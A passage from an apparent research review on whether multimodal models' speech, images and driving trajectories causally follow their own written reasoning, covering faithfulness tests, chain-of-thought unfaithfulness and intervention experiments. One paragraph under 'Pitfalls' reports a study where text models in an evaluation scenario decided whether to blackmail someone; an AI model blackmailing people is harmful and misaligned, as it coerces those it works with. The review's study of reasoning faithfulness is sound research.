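Attention weights record how strongly each token draws on earlier ones. Song and colleagues calculated the share of attention from the planned trajectory's tokens that went to each part of the context. In the final layer, 19% went to the reasoning, 27% to the written facts about the car, and less than 2% to the images. They describe high attention to the reasoning as a sign of correlation.

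Attention alone doesn't show that the text caused the output. It measures how much of a token's vector the network mixes in, but not what the vector contains or whether later layers use it. A text token's vector can also carry camera information, so a model can attend strongly to its text and still base its decision on the image. A small share of attention can be enough if one word, such as "left", determines the output. A long passage may also collect more attention because it has more tokens.

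Other internal methods have the same limit unless they intervene on the model. A *probe* is a small classifier that reads information from a model's hidden states. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) cites work in which researchers read a model's answer from its hidden states before the model had written any reasoning. This suggests an early decision. The same researchers also found that steering the model had large effects, which is causal evidence. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) instead makes a model unlearn the knowledge behind one reasoning step and checks whether its prediction changes. Both methods require access to the model's internals, which outsiders rarely have for commercial systems.

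### Do the text-model tests work?

Checking whether a faithfulness test works requires cases where the correct verdict is known. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, created such cases by altering the facts that models rely on. For example, one version of a model treats Berlin as the capital of France, and another treats London as the capital. Both answer no when asked whether Paris is the capital, but for different reasons, so each version's explanation is unfaithful to the other version. A good test should score a version's own explanation higher than the other's, and guessing would succeed half the time.

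None of the tests beat chance across all tasks and models. The filler test picked the right explanation 82% of the time for one model on fact-checking questions but only 28% of the time for another. Paraphrasing did best, beating chance in five of eight comparisons. These results depend on the altered beliefs taking hold, and on one of the four tasks they often seem not to have. *CASE* (2026) cites Zaman and Srivastava for the view that filler and early answering are among the most reliable tests, but the 28% result shows that the filler test isn't reliable for every model.

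Measuring the size of a change worked much better than recording whether the answer changed. On the fact-checking questions, a yes-or-no version of the filler test succeeded less than 1% of the time, presumably because it usually gave both explanations the same score and ties counted as failures. This result favours testing trajectories, where researchers can measure small shifts in metres.

Other work also found that results vary by model. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) compared tests with reference labels on algebra problems. For the test that adds mistakes, agreement with the labels was κ = 0.54 for one small model and 0.11 for another. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* mentions a 2026 study in which tests of this kind did worse than chance on constructed cases. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites earlier evidence that different measures disagree on the same data. *Legibility is Not Interpretability*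 (2026) argues that most tests judge a whole response and miss the role of individual steps.

*From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* concludes that existing scores are only proxies, because nobody knows the model's true reasoning. This criticism applies more to claims about faithfulness than to claims about causal dependence, because researchers can directly observe whether a trajectory changes when they edit the text.

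### Pitfalls

**Text the model would not write** Macar and colleagues inserted sentences expressing doubt or ethical concerns into the reasoning of text-only models that were deciding whether to blackmail someone. Sentences that were handwritten, or taken from other models or from the same model in other contexts, had almost no effect on the decision. They then had the model generate many continuations at the same point and kept those with the desired meaning. These had much larger effects, in some cases eliminating blackmail.

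By this standard, even the swap edit for driving models uses foreign text, since the sentence comes from another scene. A weak response to the edit could therefore understate how much the model normally relies on its text. The problem may be smaller for driving models that produce a trajectory straight after the edit, because they cannot reason further and override the inserted sentence, as the blackmail models could. Foreign text can also exaggerate an effect, since deleting the text or cutting it off mid-thought may disrupt a model that has never received such input.

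**Small samples.** On the 66 scenes with painted hazards, Foutter and colleagues report that text and trajectory both responded properly in 7.6% of cases for their model and 4.6% for another model, a 1.6-fold improvement. Those rates amount to about five scenes and three scenes, so chance could easily explain the difference. Showing that an edit has no effect also requires many scenes. If the decision stays the same in all of 20 independent scenes, the true rate of change could still be as high as 14% at the 95% confidence level. Running the same 20 scenes with more random seeds reduces noise within each scene but doesn't make the scenes more representative.

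A score for correctness or quality may not show whether the output followed the text. Paul and colleagues calculate their effects from accuracy. If altered reasoning moves a model from one wrong answer to another, accuracy stays the same and the measured effect is zero, even though the answer followed the text. Song and colleagues replaced the stated decision in a driving model's reasoning with an incompatible one from another scene, and the planning score fell only from 92.56 to 92.39. This small drop does not establish that the model ignored the text, because the planning score measures driving quality and two different paths can both be good. Comparing the new trajectory with the one the model produced before the replacement, as the paired contrast does, avoids this problem.

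## Does a speaking model say what its text says?

A voice assistant asked how long to boil an egg can fail in at least three ways. It may write "seven minutes" but say "seventy". It may write a worse answer than usual because it also has to speak, and then read that answer out perfectly. Or it may say the right words in a tone that changes their meaning. Comparing the text with a transcript of the speech can reveal the first failure but not the other two.

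### How closely the words match

Li and colleagues compared scripts with transcripts for twelve models, and ten were 91 to 99% consistent. *VocalBench-zh* ran a similar check on fourteen models but counted errors in phonemes, the basic sounds of a language. Many Chinese characters sound alike, so a speech recogniser may pick the wrong character for a correctly spoken syllable, which adds a character error but no phoneme error. The table gives both error rates for the twelve models.

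| Model | Word or character errors (TELEVAL) | Phoneme errors (VocalBench-zh) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| LLaMA-Omni2 | 1.8% | 1.9% |
| Freeze-Omni | 1.9% | 1.6% |
| GPT-4o-Audio | 1.9% | not tested |
| Qwen3-Omni | 2.1% | 12.2% |
| Kimi-Audio | 3.3% | 0.8% |
| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | 4.3% | 14.2% |
| GLM-4-Voice | 5.6% | 2.2% |
| Step-Audio-2-mini | 5.7% | 33.9% |
| Baichuan-Omni-1.5 | 8.7% | 21.3% |
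| SpeechGPT-2.0-preview | 16.7% | not tested |
| MiMo-Audio-Instruct | 68.4% | 2.8% |

*VocalBench-zh* also tested a conventional chain of recogniser, text model and synthesiser, which had an error rate of 0.8%. The synthesiser receives only words, so synthesis errors and mistakes by the recogniser used for scoring account for roughly 0.8% on their own. Qwen2.5-Omni and Kimi-Audio had similar error rates.

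The tests give very different error rates for some models, especially MiMo-Audio and Step-Audio-2-mini, so these rates are not fixed properties of a model. Li and colleagues had every model always choose its most probable next token. MiMo-Audio also had the worst sound quality of the twelve models, so its speech may have broken down under this setting. Error rates also depend on the length of the answers. In *VocalBench-zh*, several models' speech matched their text closely in short answers but much less closely in long ones, often because some answers broke down.

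A few broken answers can dominate an average error rate. Suppose 97 of 100 equally long answers have an error rate of 1%, and the other three repeat a phrase until their error rate reaches 1,000%. The average is about 31%, although almost every answer is fine. The share of answers with a serious mismatch between speech and text would be more informative.

Some text is also much harder to read aloud. *InteractiveOmni* (2025) reports that when Qwen2.5-Omni read out prepared text, its word error rate was 1.7% for sentences with complex syntax, 27% for text with foreign words and 64% for text with difficult pronunciation. The speech recogniser probably caused some of these errors by misspelling unusual words. But the same model has the lowest error rates in the table above, so a good score in ordinary conversation doesn't guarantee that a model will read out everything it writes correctly. Stronger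 language models may make the problem worse, since *VocalBench-zh* found that they often write lists and mathematical expressions, which are difficult to speak.

### Scoring the same answer in text and in speech

With an error rate of 2% per word, 64% of 50-word answers would contain at least one error if errors were independent (1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.64). Most of these errors would be harmless, but some would fall on the word that answers the question. One way to count the harmful errors is to score each answer twice, first from the text and then from a transcript of the speech.

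Chiang and colleagues did this for spoken maths questions. In seven set-ups, average accuracy was 2.9 to 6.4 percentage points lower in speech. GLM-4-Voice's accuracy, for example, fell from 53.1% to 47.5%. The largest drop on a single dataset was 11 points, on a small set of addition and subtraction problems.

*Spoken Language Models that Think Aloud* (Ao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar difference for factual questions. The model answered 42.3% of them correctly in text and 39.5% in speech. An answer counted only if the transcript contained the exact expected words, so a correct spoken answer could be marked wrong if the speech recogniser misspelled a name. The true difference may therefore be smaller.

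These differences are net figures. If the text is right and the speech wrong in 5% of answers, and the reverse happens in 1%, the speech's accuracy is only 4 points lower than the text's. If the text and the speech are both wrong in different ways, the mismatch doesn't affect the difference in accuracy.

### Speaking can make the text worse

A larger loss can occur before any word reaches the voice. *Reducing the Output-Mode Gap in Speech Language Models* gave two models the same spoken questions twice. In one mode the models only wrote their answers, and in the other they wrote and spoke them. The *output-mode gap* is the difference in accuracy between the two sets of written answers:

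gap = accuracy(text, writing only) − accuracy(text, writing and speaking)

On 1,402 spoken maths questions, Step-Audio-2-mini's written answers fell from 75.3% correct to 32.5% when it also had to speak. Baichuan-Audio's fell from 66.3% to 53.9%. The drop also appeared on 1,000 reasoning questions that people had recorded. For Step-Audio-2-mini, it was 8.2 points when the instructions asked for a short answer and 19.0 points when they asked for explicit reasoning.

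This gap arises because the text gets worse, not because the speech departs from it. For example, a model may write "seven minutes" when it only has to write, but "ten minutes" when it also has to speak. If it then says "ten minutes", its speech still matches its text.

Both models alternate between text and sound tokens, so the sound tokens may disturb the reasoning in the next piece of text. Switching modes may also change the answer's style and length, and the comparison can't separate these causes.

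To narrow the gap, the study used the model's own writing-only mode as a teacher. The model first generates an answer in text and sound. A frozen copy then receives the same question and the same text so far, without the sound tokens, and predicts the next text token. If qᵢ(v) is the probability that the frozen copy gives to token v at text position i, and pᵢ(v) is the probability from the model in training, the loss at that position is

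Lᵢ = −Σᵥ qᵢ(v) log pᵢ(v)

A second penalty keeps the model's sound-token predictions close to the original ones. The table shows accuracy on the spoken maths questions before and after this training.

| Model | Text, writing only | Text, writing and speaking | Transcribed speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-Audio-2-mini, before | 75.3% | 32.5% | 28.7% |
| Step-Audio-2-mini, after | 75.2% | 58.9% | 36.2% |
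| Baichuan-Audio, before | 66.3% | 53.9% | 50.1% |
| Baichuan-Audio, after | 69.5% | 60.1% | 53.1% |

Before training, Step-Audio-2-mini scored 46.7 points lower when speaking than when only writing. Worse text accounted for 42.9 of those points, and the step from text to speech for only 3.8. The first and last columns alone don't show this split, so a reader could easily mistake errors in the text for a failure of the speech to follow it.

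Training cut the output-mode gap for Step-Audio-2-mini to 16.3 points, while ordinary fine-tuning on the model's own writing-only answers left it at 44.4. But most of the improvement did not carry over to the speech, because the difference between text and speech scores grew from 3.8 to 22.8 points. On at least 22.8% of the questions, the trained model wrote a correct answer that was missing from its transcribed speech. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the text improved by 17 points and the speech did not improve.

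The speech may have ended too early. This kind of model produces text ahead of the matching sound, and the test limited each answer to 4,096 text and sound tokens combined, so a long answer could reach the limit after the model had written the result but before it had spoken it. The model may also have skipped or garbled words when speaking. In either case, training a model to write better scripts can weaken the match between script and speech. A variant that let the frozen copy influence the choice between text and sound tokens reached 60.7% in text but only 11.2% in speech.

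Some models are deliberately designed to give different written and spoken answers. *Liberating LLM Capabilities in Full-Duplex Speech Models* (2026) describes one that shows the user its written answer while it speaks. On school maths problems, the written answers scored 76.8 and the speech alone scored 61.3. Counting word errors between the two would be pointless because the speech is not meant to read the written answer aloud, so the study used GPT-5 to judge whether they agreed on the facts.

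### Tone that the script does not specify

A transcript keeps the words and discards how the model spoke them. Let T(y) be the transcript of a recording y. If y₁ is a sincere "great idea" and y₂ a sarcastic one, then

T(y₁) = T(y₂) = "great idea"

Both recordings match the script, although they have opposite meanings. Emphasis can have a similar effect. "You can take *two* tablets" suggests a limit, while "you *can* take two tablets" sounds like permission. If the script has no note on delivery, both versions follow it. Anyone who moderates only the transcripts will miss these differences.

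Measurements of emotion suggest that a model can speak the words of its text in an unsuitable tone. Li and colleagues used a classifier to estimate the emotion in each voice and compared it with the emotions that human annotators had marked as suitable. Scores ranged from 24% to 52%. GPT-4o-Audio had the lowest score, although it scored 98% on matching its speech to its text.

This test measures whether the voice conveys a suitable emotion, not whether it matches the script, so a flat voice reading a flat script would also score badly. But models with more empathetic text did not always have more empathetic voices. When the user's words hinted at their feelings, MiniCPM-o scored higher than Freeze-Omni for the empathy of its text (52 to 24) but lower for the empathy of its voice (28 to 39). The text and voice scores use different scales, so only the change in ranking is meaningful.

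The same weakness appears with instructions about delivery. *VocalBench-zh* includes requests to repeat a sentence angrily or at half speed. A model that repeated the sentence calmly at normal speed would ignore the request but still produce a perfect transcript. The models that followed instructions best overall led only because of their content, and they still had trouble controlling speed and emotion.

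The user's tone can also affect the model's voice. Chou and colleagues synthesised sentences in happy, sad and angry voices and kept only the opening, such as "I noticed that the bread in the kitchen", which had the same words in all three versions. Their model continued each opening, writing each word just before speaking it. A classifier matched the continuation to the original emotion 58% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. A similar model that wrote no text reached 56%.

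A model that writes first therefore still retains information about the emotion. That information may reach the voice through the text or separately from it. After hearing a sad voice, the model might write that the bread has gone mouldy, and those words could affect how it speaks. Forcing the model to speak the same continuation after all three openings would show whether the emotion can affect the voice without changing the words. Chou and colleagues call their test preliminary, and it relies on a single emotion classifier.

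### Reasoning that the model does not speak

Some speech models write a reasoning trace as well as a script. The user never hears the trace, so comparing its words with the speech can't show whether the model followed it. We would have to test whether a different trace leads to a different answer.

Chiang and colleagues tested this on the version of their model that writes a piece of reasoning before each piece of speech. They replaced its reasoning with text from four other language models. Reasoning from stronger models generally raised accuracy on maths questions, and reasoning from the weakest, Llama-3.2-1B, lowered it.

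The improvement is better evidence than the decline. Unfamiliar text could lower accuracy just by disrupting the model, but disruption can hardly help it solve more problems, so the model must have used some of the content. A more direct test would insert reasoning that leads to a particular wrong number and check whether the model says that number. Chiang and colleagues generally scored the text of the answers, so their experiment links the reasoning to the script. The measurement above covers the step from script to voice, where this model lost about six points.

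In another experiment, the researchers shortened each piece of reasoning from 100 tokens to as few as 60, so the model had done less of the calculation by the time it spoke. Accuracy mostly fell as the pieces got shorter. They also trained one model to answer with or without reasoning, depending on its instructions. Its accuracy in transcribed speech was 73.4% with reasoning and 64.5% without. Since the weights were the same in both cases, extra training can't explain the difference.

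But the written reasoning is not always complete. In one example, Hannah can see 40% of 300 fireworks. The model said "120" when its written reasoning had reached 300 but had not yet taken 40% of it. About 5% of 1,310 answers to GSM8K questions contained a result that the model had not yet worked out in its written reasoning. In these cases, it must have done part of the calculation while producing the answer.

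This evidence comes from maths, where the training data make the model more likely to rely on its reasoning. Chiang and colleagues made the spoken maths answers by summarising worked solutions, so the reasoning determined the answer. For ordinary conversation, they started with existing answers and had GPT-4o write reasoning to fit them. A model could learn from such examples to produce plausible reasoning without using it to answer.

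Ao and colleagues fill the silence during reasoning with short progress remarks. A small language model generates these from the main model's hidden states, and the main model adds them to its context before it answers. On spoken maths questions, this system was 87.6% accurate, compared with 88.5% for a model that reasoned in silence before answering and 74.5% for one trained without reasoning. The average silence fell from 12.8 seconds to 0.4 seconds.

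The accuracy figures show that reasoning is useful, but they come from separately trained models, so they don't establish that a particular answer depends on its trace. In a study where people compared 50 pairs of outputs, Ao and colleagues also observed that the remarks generally agreed with the final answers. This agreement would be expected from the training data, because the researchers had removed reasoning that contradicted the answer and rewritten the answers to fit the remarks.

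The remarks also don't give a full picture of the reasoning. The system produces the first one before any reasoning exists, so it can only reflect the question. Later remarks can reveal more. In one example, the user says a boat is 64 seconds from shore, and the model remarks that the distance is really 64 feet. A listener could correct this mistake before hearing the answer, but Ao and colleagues only simulated such an interruption.

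### Why speech follows its script closely

High agreement is stronger evidence that a model uses its text for speech models than for AutoVLA, the driving model that Manalu and colleagues tested. AutoVLA went to the side stated in its text in 93% of scenes, which is within the range of most speech models, but there were only two sides, and the road could determine both the text and the trajectory. Matching a 50-word answer word for word is much harder without using the text, because the question allows so many wordings.

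Reading tests provide more direct evidence because the experimenter chooses the text, in effect intervening on the script. *InteractiveOmni* reports that Qwen2.5-Omni read standard test sentences with a word error rate of 1.7% in Chinese and 2.7% in English, so its speech depends on the text's content. In contrast, editing AutoVLA's reasoning barely changed its trajectory.

The difference probably comes partly from training, which rewards a speaking model more for using its script than it rewards a driving model for using its reasoning. The task also matters, because reading aloud requires no judgement about what to say, whereas a driving model has to turn a phrase like "slow down" into a precise path.

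This advantage applies only to words, and even there it is limited. Reading tests usually leave out the conversation, which could lead the model to depart from the script. Further training can also cause a model to leave many of its correct written answers unspoken, as happened with Step-Audio-2-mini.

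## Do generated images show what the text specifies?

Image models depart from their text plans far more often than speaking models do. Yang and colleagues found that Bagel worked out what to draw in 93% of their tasks but produced a correct picture in only 18%. When they gave it only its own refined prompt, it drew 63% of the pictures correctly. So Bagel could often draw what it had described, but other text in its context interfered.

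### The UReason experiment

The UReason benchmark contains 2,000 tasks, divided equally among computer code, arithmetic, spatial layout, object attributes, and lettering. Human annotators wrote 500 of the tasks, then selected and checked the other 1,500 from variations that a language model proposed. No task states outright what the picture should show, so the model being tested has to work it out.

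In one arithmetic task, a table holds three apples. Someone moves two into a bowl, then puts one back on the table. The picture should show two apples on the table and one in the bowl. Bagel reasoned correctly and wrote a refined prompt with these numbers, but its picture had three apples on the table and one in the bowl. The starting count of three may have influenced the picture, though a single example can't establish this.

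Yang and colleagues ran eight open models in three ways. With *prompt only*, the model draws from only the task. With *reasoning first*, which is how these models normally work, it draws with the task, its intermediate reasoning and its refined prompt in context. With *refined prompt alone*, it draws from only that prompt. An automatic judge, Qwen3-VL, checks whether each picture meets its task's criterion. The table gives accuracy on a subset of 500 tasks.

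| Model | Prompt only | Reasoning first | Refined prompt alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bagel | 6.6% | 17.8% | 62.6% |
| UniCoT-v2 | 4.2% | 23.4% | 62.0% |
| SRUM | 6.2% | 16.6% | 59.8% |
| Bagel-Zebra-CoT | 6.2% | 14.4% | 51.8% |
| ThinkMorph | 5.4% | 15.4% | 51.4% |
| UniCoT | 8.2% | 22.0% | 48.6% |
| T2I-R1 | 4.8% | 5.2% | 24.2% |
| UniMoE2 | 5.0% | 6.8% | 14.4% |

Reasoning helped all eight models, although T2I-R1 produced only two more correct pictures out of 500. Keeping only the refined prompt and discarding the rest of the reasoning then raised scores by a further 7.6 to 44.8 points. Results were similar on the full set of 2,000 tasks. Several of the models are further-trained versions of Bagel, so the eight results are not all independent.

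The improvement was largest for lettering, where Bagel's accuracy rose from 11% to 86%. In one failure where reasoning came first, the refined prompt contained the word "FIRE" but the image showed "EIME".

### How the surrounding text interferes

The refined prompt is in the model's context in both cases, so its presence can't explain the difference between them. Text length doesn't explain much of it either. When Yang and colleagues repeated the refined prompt eight times, Bagel's accuracy fell only from 62.6% to 56.6%.

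They then kept the refined prompt fixed and varied the thoughts in front of it. Accuracy was 21.0% with Bagel's own thoughts and 16.4% with thoughts from an unrelated task. The unrelated thoughts lowered accuracy more, so interference between a story's earlier and final numbers isn't the only problem. Bagel's own thoughts may do less harm because they usually contain the right answer.

Because this experiment is an intervention, it shows that Bagel's pictures depend causally on the intermediate thoughts. But much of this dependence is unwanted, because things the text mentions only to rule out can end up in the picture. In one task, a vendor is about to put sour cream on a taco when the customer refuses dairy. Bagel correctly reasoned that the taco should have no cream, but the picture included it. The word "cream" in the reasoning was among the ten words that the image tokens in that area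 attended to most. In another task, a short program removes a driver's sunglasses when the car enters a tunnel. Bagel interpreted the program correctly but still drew the sunglasses.

Average attention fits the result of swapping the thoughts, though it is only correlational evidence. While generating an image, Bagel's attention to each token of its thoughts was about half its attention to each token of the refined prompt (2.56 against 4.85, in units of 10⁻⁴). The thoughts are roughly three times as long, so in total they probably received more attention than the refined prompt did. ThinkMorph and T2I-R1 showed similar patterns.

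Li, Li and colleagues (2025) had already described a case like this in *GIR-Bench*. They asked Bagel for a picture containing a famous phrase without naming it. In its reasoning, Bagel identified the phrase as "I Have a Dream" and put it into an expanded prompt, but the picture did not show those words. When they gave Bagel only the expanded prompt, the words appeared.

They also found that the effect of reasoning varied by task. Some of their prompts contained puzzles, such as four animals, all ducks or dogs, with ten legs in total. Reasoning raised the share of pictures with the right animals from 5.6% to 24.9%. But on tasks with hidden slogans and quotations, Bagel's score fell from 0.163 to 0.120 when it reasoned first. Similarly, in UReason, reasoning in the normal context hardly improved Bagel's lettering.

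### Limits of the comparison

Yang and colleagues scored the pictures against the correct answer rather than the model's own text, so a picture that matched a miscount in the text would have counted as wrong. This makes little difference for Bagel because 93.4% of its reasoning was correct. For four other models, the share ranged from 86 to 92%. There are no such figures for T2I-R1 and UniMoE2, whose low scores could come from bad descriptions, poor drawing or both.

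Using the refined prompt alone removes both the original request and the thoughts, so the comparison doesn't show which of them interferes. In the experiment with the fixed refined prompt, adding only Bagel's thoughts lowered accuracy to 21.0%, not far above the 17.8% in normal use. The thoughts therefore seem to cause most of the drop in accuracy.

The automatic judge also makes mistakes. Three graduate students checked verdicts for three of the models and agreed with 92 to 93% of the judge's verdicts on pictures. They agreed with 96 to 97% of the verdicts from a separate judge that assessed the reasoning. An error rate of 7 or 8% could account for much of the 4 to 8% accuracy with prompt only, but not for a 45-point difference. When the researchers used two Gemini models as judges for UniCoT, the gain from the refined prompt alone stayed at 26 to 27 points.

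### Wrong text, unused text and pictures the model cannot draw

A picture can be wrong because the text was wrong, because the model didn't use the text properly, or because it couldn't draw what the text described. Another experiment by Yang and colleagues helps to separate these causes. Gemini 3.1 Pro used the correct answer to write an ideal refined prompt for each task, and people verified the prompts. Bagel's accuracy was 69.6% when it was given only these prompts.

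Combining this figure with the earlier ones gives a rough breakdown for every 100 tasks.

| Outcome for Bagel | Per 100 tasks | Share of failures in normal use |
|---|---|---|
| Correct in normal use | 17.8 | |
| Correct once the surrounding text is gone | 44.8 | 54.5% |
| Correct only with the ideal prompt | 7.0 | 8.5% |
| Wrong even with the ideal prompt | 30.4 | 37.0% |

By this estimate, interference from other text caused more than half of Bagel's failures, limits on its drawing ability caused over a third, and wrong or unclear refined prompts caused fewer than a tenth. These shares are differences between averages, so they don't identify why a particular picture failed.

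The researchers also sorted the failures by type. The reasoning was wrong in 5.8% of them. In 10.6%, Bagel misread the instruction, for example by drawing lines of code instead of what the code described. In 8.2%, it added things that weren't mentioned, such as yellow roses in a garden. In the remaining 75.4%, the reasoning was correct but the picture was wrong. This last group includes both cases where Bagel didn't use the text and cases where it couldn't draw what the text described, so the comparison with the refined prompt alone is more informative.

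Wrong text can matter more when a task requires knowledge. For *T2I-ReasonBench*, Sun, Fang and colleagues (2025) wrote 900 prompts that involve idioms, designs such as posters, unnamed people or places, and science. They used the same questions to score each model's pictures and the descriptions its text component gave when asked separately what each picture should show. The table compares scores, out of 90, for Bagel and Google's Nano Banana, a closed product.

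| Task | Bagel, text | Bagel, picture | Nano Banana, text | Nano Banana, picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idioms | 52.0 | 41.7 | 76.7 | 80.1 |
| Posters and other designs | 84.4 | 43.2 | 86.8 | 85.5 |
| Unnamed people, places and things | 67.6 | 47.8 | 75.1 | 77.7 |
| Science | 76.4 | 56.0 | 80.9 | 76.2 |

Bagel often failed to explain idioms, so many of its pictures would have been wrong even if it had drawn its descriptions perfectly. For posters, the descriptions were nearly faultless, but the pictures scored about half as high. Nano Banana's pictures scored higher than its descriptions in two of the four groups, so the text score is not a strict upper limit for the picture, although Sun and colleagues call it a theoretical one. The models wrote these descriptions in response to a separate request, so the descriptions are not the text plans that guided the pictures.

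In another experiment, Sun and colleagues had GPT-4o turn each request into an explicit description before passing it to the image model. Bagel's overall score rose from 57.6 to 74.6 out of 100, and that of Janus-Pro, another unified model, rose from 41.0 to 66.5. They conclude that reasoning is the main bottleneck for current models. This conclusion seems too strong for Bagel, which wrote its own reasoning before drawing from the original requests but not before drawing from GPT-4o's descriptions. Some of its improvement may therefore have come from removing that reasoning rather than from the better descriptions. On UReason, Bagel's own refined prompts worked about as well as those of a much larger language model.

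*Does Understanding Inform Generation in Unified Multimodal Models?* (2025) similarly distinguishes between missing knowledge, failed reasoning and a failure to transfer what the model knows to the picture. The study added new facts to the part of a model that understands text and tested whether the model could use them when drawing. Models struggled, but writing out their reasoning first helped. So the text can carry useful information to the picture, even though it also causes interference.

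*Are Text-to-Image Models Inductivist Turkeys?* (Lei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 1,092 scenarios, each of which changed a law of nature. One version of the prompt also described the visible result, for example that ice is heavier than water and the cubes are lying at the bottom of the glass. Every model scored lower on these prompts than on ordinary ones, even though it didn't have to work out the result. SANA 1.5, an open image generator, scored 0.82 out of 1 on the ordinary prompts and 0.35 on these. Part of the drop comes from the scoring, which gives an unusual picture zero if the model failed the ordinary version of the same scenario. Replacing familiar nouns with equivalent descriptions improved the scores, which suggests that a familiar noun can lead a model to draw the thing as it usually looks.

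*PlanViz* (2026) tested models on pictures that have to convey detailed information, such as routes and workflow diagrams. Three of four unified models wrote meaningful plans in the required format, but none of the four produced useful pictures. Some open models drew the basic structure, such as a curved line for a route, but left out the place names or the actual steps.

### Editing and reasoning with several pictures

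In image editing, the model has to preserve much of the original picture, so it can't rely on the text plan alone. *ROVER* (Liang, Chow and colleagues, 2025) tested this kind of generation on 908 tasks, each with one or more input pictures. A GPT-4.1 judge rated the quality of the written reasoning, the agreement between the reasoning and the new picture, and how well the picture matched the intended result. Unlike UReason's accuracy, the agreement rating measures consistency.

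Nano Banana averaged 82.3 out of 100 for agreement between its text and images, and Bagel averaged 64.4. Both did much worse on logic and maths, where Nano Banana scored 66.1 and Bagel 26.2. The gap between reasoning and agreement was clearest in Step1X-Edit, an open editing model that scored 77.5 for reasoning on those tasks but only 35.5 for agreement. These figures are average ratings, so a score of 35.5 doesn't mean that 35.5% of the pictures followed the text. Liang and colleagues compared the judge with four human experts and found larger discrepancies for reasoning than for image quality.

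Even high agreement between the text and the generated image wouldn't show that a model used its text, because in image editing, the instruction and the input image can determine both the text and the output image.

*ThinkDrag* (2026) studied edits in which the user drags points in a picture to new positions. Reasoning before editing gave a better result than editing directly in 75 of 145 cases, which is close to chance. It helped more often when the user dragged several points (56%) than when they dragged one (36%). A judge also checked whether the written reasoning described the intended edit, but this check doesn't show whether the edited picture followed the reasoning.

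Some models alternate between text and pictures while solving a problem, so an error in a picture can affect the text that follows. *Bridging Modal Isolation in Interleaved Thinking* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a maze. The model writes a series of moves, then draws a path that doesn't match them and passes through walls. With this picture as input, it writes that the path hits no walls and gives a confident wrong answer.

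They measured both steps in versions of Bagel that they had trained separately for four kinds of puzzle. The pictures were correct in 49% of cases for rearranging objects, 56% for Sokoban (a game about pushing boxes), 73% for tracking a ball and 80% for mazes. Further training that rewarded correct pictures raised these figures to between 59% and 88%. The text before each picture apparently came from correct solutions, so wrong plans can't explain the failures. The text after a picture passed the judge's check in 53% to 83% of cases before the further training.

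A solution that uses several pictures can easily contain an error even when each one is usually correct. If each picture has an 80% chance of being correct and errors are independent, all five pictures in a solution will be correct only 33% of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). The figure could be lower if one wrong picture makes the next more likely to be wrong, or higher if the model corrects its mistakes.

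### Closed products that may rewrite prompts

Yang and colleagues left out closed products such as Nano Banana Pro because they could not run the same comparison on them. Google doesn't disclose whether the product is a single model or several, or whether it rewrites the user's prompt. According to its documentation, the system reasons, makes a draft image and refines it, but users can't retrieve the full reasoning. Without the refined prompt, nobody outside Google can generate an image from it alone.

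Asked to draw the city that hosted the 2021 Summer Olympics, Nano Banana named Tokyo and listed landmarks to include before it drew the picture. OpenAI's GPT-Image-1 showed no such text, so Sun and colleagues requested a description separately. The description generally matched the picture, and they infer that the image generator makes full use of the model's reasoning. But a system could interpret the same request correctly both times without the description or the picture depending on the other.

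Outsiders can still learn something by changing the request. With explicit descriptions from GPT-4o, GPT-Image-1's score rose only from 87.8 to 89.9, and Nano Banana's fell from 90.3 to 89.9. Perhaps these products already turn requests into such descriptions internally, but their scores were already high, which left little room for improvement.

Both kinds of failure also occur in these products. In one case, Nano Banana's written analysis missed the physical implications of a request, and the picture was wrong in the same way. In another, GPT-4o's description correctly identified what a request referred to, but the picture left out the implied meaning. The text seems to have gone unused in the second case, but this is uncertain because the description and the picture came from separate requests. If a product shows the user one text but gives its image generator another, a mismatch between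 the picture and the visible text doesn't establish that the generator ignored its instructions.

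## Does a driving model's trajectory follow its stated reasons?

In the driving models tested so far, a trajectory that agrees with the text does not necessarily depend on what the text means. AutoVLA's trajectory usually goes to the side its text names, but rewriting the stated reasons changes the trajectory only slightly. Rewriting the reasons changes Alpamayo 1.5's trajectory much more, yet that model's trajectory ends on the stated side in fewer than half of the scenes where the text names one. The way researchers measured agreement probably explains part of that low score.

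### Rewriting the reasons

Manalu and colleagues edited the reasoning of AutoVLA, ORION, Alpamayo-R1 and Alpamayo 1.5. They used 799 recorded scenes from the DriveLM dataset and 349 driving events from PhysicalAI-AV, a collection of real drives published by NVIDIA, and ran every test with three random seeds.

The table gives the average paired contrast for each edit, in metres. Deletion and dots remove the content of the text, and the other three edits change the stated decision. In "Rewrite", another language model writes in a mistaken decision. The last column gives the shift when the researchers blanked the cameras.

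| Model and dataset | Delete | Dots | Rewrite | Negate | Swap | Cameras blanked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 2.37 |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.26 | 0.04 | 0.11 | 2.58 |
| ORION, DriveLM | 0.18 | 0.19 | −0.02 | 0.11 | 0.02 | 2.41 |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.22 | 0.03 | 0.48 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 3.24 |
| Alpamayo 1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.48 | 3.28 |

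All three changes of meaning clearly affected Alpamayo 1.5's trajectory, by 14 to 19% as much as blanking the cameras did. A rewritten decision moved the end of the trajectory about two metres further than a paraphrase did. Deleting the text made almost no difference. These results would make sense if the model's own sentence usually agrees with what the cameras show. Deleting it would then remove little information, while replacing it with one that contradicts the cameras would change the trajectory.

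AutoVLA and ORION reacted more to missing text than to changed meaning. Deleting the text or replacing it with dots moved their trajectories by an average of about 16% of the camera effect, while changing its meaning moved them by about 3%. AutoVLA was still somewhat sensitive to meaning, since rewriting its decisions moved its trajectory by 8% of the camera effect on DriveLM and 10% on PhysicalAI-AV.

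The edits also replaced different amounts of text. Alpamayo's reasoning is a single sentence, so an edit could change all of it. In AutoVLA, the researchers changed only the part that explains the action, and in ORION, only the justification that follows the recommended action. The unedited text may have kept AutoVLA's and ORION's trajectories from changing, which makes the comparison between models less certain.

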